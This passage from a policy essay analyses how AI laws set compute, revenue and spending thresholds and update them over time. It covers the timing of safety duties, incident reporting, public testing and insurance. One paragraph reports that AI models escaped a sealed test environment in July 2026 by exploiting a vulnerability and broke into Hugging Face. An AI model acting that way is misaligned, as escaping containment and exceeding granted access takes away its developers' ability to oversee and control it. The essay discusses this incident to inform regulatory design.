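The 30% is only an assumption, and the recent history of H100 rents shows that prices can also rise. If computing became 40% more expensive in a year, the risk figure would rise to $140 million, the new price of the same run, while inflation would raise the capacity figure to $103 million. The risk figure follows the price of computing and the capacity figure follows general inflation, so the two can rise together, although the price of computing has fallen over the long run.

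The capacity figure should follow the cost of compliance, which consumer prices track only roughly. If software cut the cost of writing and testing a safety plan in half, the capacity figure would drop to about $55 million after three years. If Congress added expensive outside verification, it would go up. The risk figure could rise if society became better at resisting the harm. If hospitals could detect a new pathogen early and manufacturers could quickly make a vaccine, a model that helps somebody design a pathogen would be less dangerous than it is now. Once those defences were working, a legislature might reasonably raise the threshold and let more such models go unregulated, even if chip and consumer prices had not changed.

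Because the FRONTIER Act allows only increases in its dollar thresholds, the Under Secretary could raise them for inflation but could not lower them as training costs fall. Over time, this would move the thresholds towards what the capacity rationale requires, although the bill ties them to catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's plan handles the problem better because it has separate numbers, so adjusting the revenue figure for inflation doesn't change the FLOP threshold. However, the inflation adjustment doesn't apply to the $1 billion spending figure. After three years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $915 million in today's money, so the spending test would gradually cover smaller developers while the revenue test stayed the same in real terms. This may be an oversight, though a drafter who thought dangerous models were becoming cheaper to develop might leave out the adjustment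 on purpose.

### Danger that comes before revenue

A lab spends money to build a model before it earns revenue from it, if it ever does. Some dangers arise long before any revenue. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and the lab can start using the model for its own research months before anyone outside sees it.

According to 余, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI said the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it hadn't yet released, had found a vulnerability in the sealed environment. A revenue threshold would have covered OpenAI because it had plenty of revenue from other products, but the unreleased model had earned nothing. The same accident could happen at a lab with only unreleased models, which a revenue threshold would put in the lightest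 tier or outside the law.

The delay can be long. Suppose the pre-revenue lab starts training on 1 March 2027, finishes on 1 September, uses the model internally for six months and releases it on 1 March 2028. From then on it earns $100 million a month. If each text were in force throughout, the duty to have a safety plan would begin at these times:

| Text | When the lab must have a safety plan |
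|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Before training starts on 1 March 2027 |
| Anthropic's plan | In 2027, since the lab already spends over $1 billion a year |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Before it deploys the model |
| FRONTIER Act | By 30 June 2028, 90 days after it becomes a large developer |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2029 |

The first three don't depend on the lab's own sales. The FRONTIER Act recalculates monthly, so it takes effect fairly quickly once money comes in, while under SB 53 a whole calendar year must end first. The lab would have had a frontier model for 16 months, and sold it for ten of them, before California required a plan. Under the June federal draft, which also used the prior calendar year, the lab would not even have had to report accidents until January 2029.

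The lowest tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover part of this period, because a developer enters them when it begins training, but the two require it to report different things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, although they also include some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control of a frontier model is enough. If a small Californian lab had an escape like the one in July, it might have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours but not the state. This isn't certain, because the bill doesn't define loss of control.

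The bill may also miss accidents during training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a lab plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and loses control of the model after 8 × 10^25, the lab is already a frontier developer because it has begun the run, but the model may not yet be a frontier model. Under a literal reading, the lab would have nothing to report. Congress could fix this by extending the definition to models that a developer is training towards the threshold.

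A model might also cross the FLOP threshold after its release. Globes reports speculation that SSI's model can update its own weights while it reads a document, which current models don't do. If that became common, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could pass 10^26 a few months after release, just from use. The FRONTIER Act counts later changes that "the developer applies", but it isn't clear whether that includes learning from a customer's document.

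If the duties start earlier, before training, the lab has no model to test, so its safety plan can only describe what it intends to do. Some labs will also write plans for runs that fail. SB 1047 responded to this partly by involving computing providers. CSIS notes that the bill put obligations on them as well as on developers. A company that rents out tens of thousands of chips knows when a very large job begins and can tell a regulator at no expense to the lab. But this doesn't work for a lab that owns its chips.

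The capacity rationale doesn't justify waiting for revenue either, at least for a lab like this one. A lab funded by investors usually has the most money just after it raises a round and before it pays for training. If lawmakers wait until the lab has sales, it may be able to pay for the plan, but it could have paid two years earlier, when the plan would have covered the training run and the months of internal use.

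A lab's revenue can also fall while its models remain just as dangerous. If a lab earns $600 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028, SB 53 treats it as a large frontier developer in 2028 and as an ordinary one from January 2029. It then no longer has to maintain its safety plan, although it still has the same models and may have less money to guard them.

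## Choosing a threshold when both purposes matter

One law can cover dangerous developers and exempt poor ones, but it will need more than one number. The drafter has to decide what each number is for, which mistakes matter most for each duty, what to measure, how to combine the measures, and who may change them. It helps to make these decisions in order because each one limits the options for the next.

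### State what each figure is for

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan describes these developers as well-resourced and the worst risks as concentrated among them. A regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, but the plan has no rule for changing the $100 million threshold. If a 10^26 run came to cost $40 million, its developer could be exempt, and the regulator couldn't tell from the plan whether that was intended or a gap in coverage.

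A purpose clause would settle this. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommended such clauses to the group writing the California report. (They work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote for themselves.) One of their examples would let a regulator extend a law only to the most advanced models in some field, or to models that substantially increase a named harm. Both conditions are about the model, so a law that also has a dollar figure needs a second clause, about means. The pair might read:

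- The agency shall set the computing threshold so that it covers models that could materially contribute to a catastrophe, and may raise or lower it.
- The agency shall set the revenue threshold so that a safety plan and audit cost a covered developer no more than 2% of its yearly revenue.

The second clause applies the burden formula from earlier, with revenue in place of the budget.

Courts will also interpret these clauses. Federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy treated motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything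 above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and lost because the department's reading was reasonable. The department would have a harder time defending that rule today, as an agency would if it reinterpreted "frontier" or "well-resourced" without explicit permission from Congress. State courts have their own rules on this, which a state drafter should check.

### Decide which mistake is worse for each duty

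Suppose a legislature is thinking of extending a duty to 50 small developers. It fears an accident costing $1 billion, the sum California uses in defining catastrophic risk. The duty pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by enough:

| Duty | Cost per developer | Cost for all 50 | Necessary fall in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, testing and outside evaluation | $1.5 million | $75 million | 7.5 percentage points |
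| Incident report, one each | $10,000 | $500,000 | 0.05 percentage points |

The $10,000 figure is a guess, though probably a high one for filling in a form. A drafter can therefore accept a lot of over-coverage for incident reports but much less for safety plans. The result also depends on the size of the disaster. If it cost $100 billion, safety plans would need to lower its probability by only 0.075 percentage points. Legislators may therefore disagree about a threshold because they disagree about how bad an accident could be.

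As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer pays for an incident report only after an incident, and the law can require less documentation for minor ones. They also cite evidence from vaccine safety that people often ignore mandatory reporting systems. A duty to report therefore needs a penalty, and SB 53 has none for smaller developers.

A mistaken order to stop work could ruin a small company, but a dollar threshold is a bad way to prevent that because it also protects dangerous small companies. Good procedural safeguards protect mainly the harmless ones. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would give the developer a quick hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order.

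### Match the measure to the duty

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds, each with a precedent in another field:

| What the threshold measures | Precedent | When an AI developer can know its figure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its head count or revenue | Workplace safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from some injury records | At any time |
| The cost of development, such as computing or money | Clean Air Act permits depend on the tons of pollution a plant could emit | Roughly, before training |
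| The model, such as its results in tests | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | The EU puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Once the purpose of the rule is clear, they would ask when the figure becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The last question matters because a company may decide that a law doesn't apply to it if no one else can check. They say this happened widely under an earlier AI policy in New York.

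They warn against generic developer thresholds and advise against using any cost threshold alone. Among cost measures, they think the amount of computing may still be the best, since it is hard to choose a sum of money that means the same thing for different developers. For safety rules, they find test results and user numbers more promising. But experts haven't agreed which tests to trust, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it.

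A law can follow both their warning about developer thresholds and their suggestion to exempt startups by revenue or head count, although the two seem contradictory. It would use the developer's size to decide who must pay for an audit, and a different test to decide whose model is dangerous.

Weil and colleagues would combine a computing threshold with tests of a model's capabilities. They also suggest judging any measure by how closely it tracks the risk, how easily a developer can get around it, how clearly a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether it will stay accurate as the technology changes. Revenue makes it easy to tell whether the law applies but tracks risk poorly, while capability tests do roughly the reverse.

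*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold can serve both purposes, because an organisation with more computing power can probably bear more scrutiny. Like other defences of compute thresholds, this argument holds only while computing is expensive. The paper also proposes raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. This would keep the burden on rich developers, but it would exempt older models from the rules whether or not they were still dangerous.

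Separate measures for separate duties avoid this problem:

- Safety plans and audits should apply to developers who have a potentially dangerous model and can afford the work.
- Incident reports should apply to everyone with a potentially dangerous model.
- Stop orders should depend on an official's finding about the particular model.

A stop order needs neither a dollar threshold nor a FLOP threshold, because thresholds are a substitute for examining the model, and somebody has examined it by the time an order is considered. Businesses will fairly object that, without a threshold, an official could threaten any software company in the country. The drafter can address this concern by listing the harms that justify an order and requiring the government to prove its case in court.

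### "And", "or" and tiers

Suppose a drafter is considering two tests, whether a developer uses more than 10^26 operations and whether it spends more than $500 million a year on AI. Under a tiered rule, a developer that meets only one test has light duties, and one that meets both has the full set.

| Developer | Operations | Yearly AI spending | Operations only | Spending only | "And" | "Or" | Tiers |
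|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big lab | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Full |
| Frugal lab | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Light |
| Maker of small models | 5 × 10^25 | $900 million | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Light |
| Startup | 10^24 | $10 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | None |

Compared with a test of operations alone, requiring developers to meet both the operations and spending tests exempts the frugal lab, while requiring only one of the two adds the maker of small models. Tiers cover both developers but impose fewer duties on them. None of these options covers the startup, even if it has distilled a dangerous model. That would take a third test, such as whether an evaluation finds dangerous biological or hacking abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests this kind of approach, with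 one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, any of which would be enough to cover a developer.

The choice between "and" and "or" is a choice between errors. Suppose two tests for danger each pick out 80% of dangerous developers and wrongly pick out 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
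|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 20% |
| Both tests ("and") | 64% | 4% |
| Either test ("or") | 96% | 36% |

Real tests tend to make some of the same mistakes, since spending and computing rise together, so the differences would be smaller.

This arithmetic applies to two signs of the same thing. A test for danger and a test for means measure different things, and for an expensive duty the law should require both. That suggests a rule of thumb, which is to use "or" between two signs of danger or two signs of means, and "and" between danger and means. A developer would then owe a safety plan and an audit if it met this condition:

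(10^26 operations **or** dangerous results in tests) **and** (high revenue **or** high AI spending)

The money tests in Anthropic's plan follow the rule of thumb. The FRONTIER Act puts "and" between revenue and spending, so it misses a well-funded lab with no revenue. Layout matters too, because "A and B or C" can be read two ways. In an early version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate put the joint test of computing and cost in one paragraph and distilled models in another, so nobody could read the $100 million threshold as applying to distilled models.

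Any formula will still cover some developers who turn out to be harmless. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the EU presumes a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Weil and colleagues suggest similar exemptions for models that are no longer in use, or that have been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. But evidence costs money, so the developers who most need an exemption may be the least able to prove they deserve one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that skilled regulators grant some exemptions quickly, which helps if the government can hire them.

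### Choose who can change the figures

Drafters can mostly automate updates to a threshold based on ability to comply by tying it to inflation or, better, to a regular survey of compliance costs. If the threshold is based on risk, someone needs the authority to raise or lower it as the evidence changes.

Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, but they expect legislators to leave it out. They cite SB 1047, saying its final draft contained only an inflation adjustment. That is true of the dollar figures but not of the FLOP thresholds, which a state agency would have set from 2027.

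Legislators have reasons to hesitate. Companies dislike surprises, agencies may stretch their powers, and a state agency may not know enough to do the job. Weil and colleagues take these concerns seriously and propose reviews on fixed dates, a list of the evidence the agency must consider, time for public comment, access to experts, and a purpose clause to limit what the agency can do.

Sometimes the number is fine but the measure is out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit stopped being a useful measure of a computer's power, and for several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the controls were "ineffective at best". Bommasani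 and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to replace a measure as well as adjust it. A federal statute should grant that power explicitly, because courts now reject an agency's claim to decide matters of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it, and replacing a FLOP threshold with a capability test could count as such a matter.

The speed of rulemaking also matters. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold that was right at the start of an 18-month process is about five times too high at the end. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline in the statute.

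The statute should also state which of the agency's goals takes priority. Maldonado wants a definition that changes with technology and stays focused on the relatively small number of models whose abilities warrant special rules. If dangerous abilities spread to hundreds of models, the agency will have to choose between covering all of them and keeping the group small.

### The dangerous developer who cannot pay

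Bommasani and colleagues describe well-designed regulation as proportionate, meaning that duties match the risk and organisations have the resources to comply. These two requirements conflict for a developer with a dangerous model and a $5 million budget. A safety programme that matches the risk might cost $1.5 million a year, or 30% of the budget, and proper security for the model could cost far more.

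One view is that a lack of money does not excuse imposing grave risks on other people. An engineered virus is no less deadly if its makers used a cheap model. SB 53's findings give this view some support, since the California Legislature wrote that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks and did not mention what developers could afford.

There is also an economic argument that reverses the usual case for small-business exemptions. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, draws on the economist Steven Shavell's point that people who can't pay for all the damage they might do will ignore any liability beyond their assets. Suppose an accident costing $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $100,000 a year would prevent it. The precaution saves society $1 million a year on average.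 A company worth $10 billion would buy it to avoid the lawsuits. A company worth $5 million can lose only $5 million, so the precaution saves it at most $5,000 a year on average, and it has no financial reason to buy it.

The threat of being sued is therefore least effective against the developers that a capacity threshold exempts. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many of the startups probably couldn't.

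The opposing view is that heavy duties would keep newcomers out of the field. Nobody knows which small developers have dangerous models until someone tests them. If 20 developers have $5 million each and one of them has a dangerous model, imposing the full programme on all of them costs $30 million a year, and 19 of them are paying to control a danger their models don't pose. Some would close as a result. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for audits, accepts that small startups unable to manage even a basic one might never launch their products. The public would lose those products, and the biggest labs would face less competition.

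This is a strong objection to making every small developer prove that it is safe. It is much weaker once a test has found a danger, because the 19 harmless companies are then no longer affected. The developer can obey a release ban for free, and if it can't afford to guard the weights, it can delete them. Losing the product may still put the company out of business, but few people would defend its right to release a model known to be capable of helping with a massacre. The main disagreement between the two sides is over who should pay to find out whether a model is dangerous.

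Lighter duties are the cheapest compromise. Small developers would report incidents, obey a ban on releasing models they know to be dangerous, and perhaps run a short set of standard tests. But incident reports arrive after the harm, and a developer that has to act only on dangers it knows about has a reason not to look too hard for them. Compulsory tests reduce the second problem, but a short test can miss a lot. As *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower limit on the harm a system could do.

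Publicly funded testing addresses more directly who pays. Under ARI's plan, government staff would examine developers themselves, but only those above its $100 million threshold, who need the help least. A legislature could extend the service to small developers and fund it with a levy on large ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises this option but warns that there is little evidence on which way of paying auditors works best. The sums are small for the industry. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending, which is nearly $10 billion a quarter, would alone raise about $40 million a year, more than the $30 million for all 20 small developers.

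The harder problem is finding people to do the work. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on this kind of evaluation. Large labs would also complain about paying for their competitors' tests. And even if a free test finds a danger, the developer may still be unable to afford the safeguards.

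Insurance would make the cost of compliance depend on how dangerous a developer's work is. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making frontier developers liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, even if they weren't careless, and requiring them to insure against that liability, as in the nuclear industry. Because its own money would be at risk, an insurer would have reason to inspect the developer, charge more for careless work and refuse the worst cases. The monopoly insurer for American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers and bases its premiums partly on inspections. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could reliably correct the incentives of smaller frontier developers.

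For the developer with $5 million, though, the premium is the problem. In the 2025 paper Trout expects insurers either to refuse this kind of risk or to charge more than 10% of the amount insured:

| Cover | Premium at 10% | Premium at 0.5%, the top of the usual range for cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $500,000 |

At 10%, even the smaller policy costs twice the developer's budget, so compulsory insurance would shut it down, just as compulsory audits would. At 0.5%, the developer could afford $100 million of cover, but that would pay for only a tenth of a $1 billion disaster. Trout prefers to require insurance only of a few major developers, and only for catastrophes. The insurance would also have to cover the right risks, and existing policies almost always exclude nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical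 infrastructure. Weil and colleagues add that insurance complements clear liability but can't replace it.

A drafter should probably start with public money for testing, plus incident reports and a release ban that apply to everyone. The exemption from costlier duties would last until a test found a serious danger. The developer would then have to find a backer to pay for safeguards, or keep the model to itself. Some newcomers would fail, but only those whose models proved dangerous. These rules would still miss a distiller who works in private, posts the weights anonymously, and never files a report, books a free test or buys insurance.
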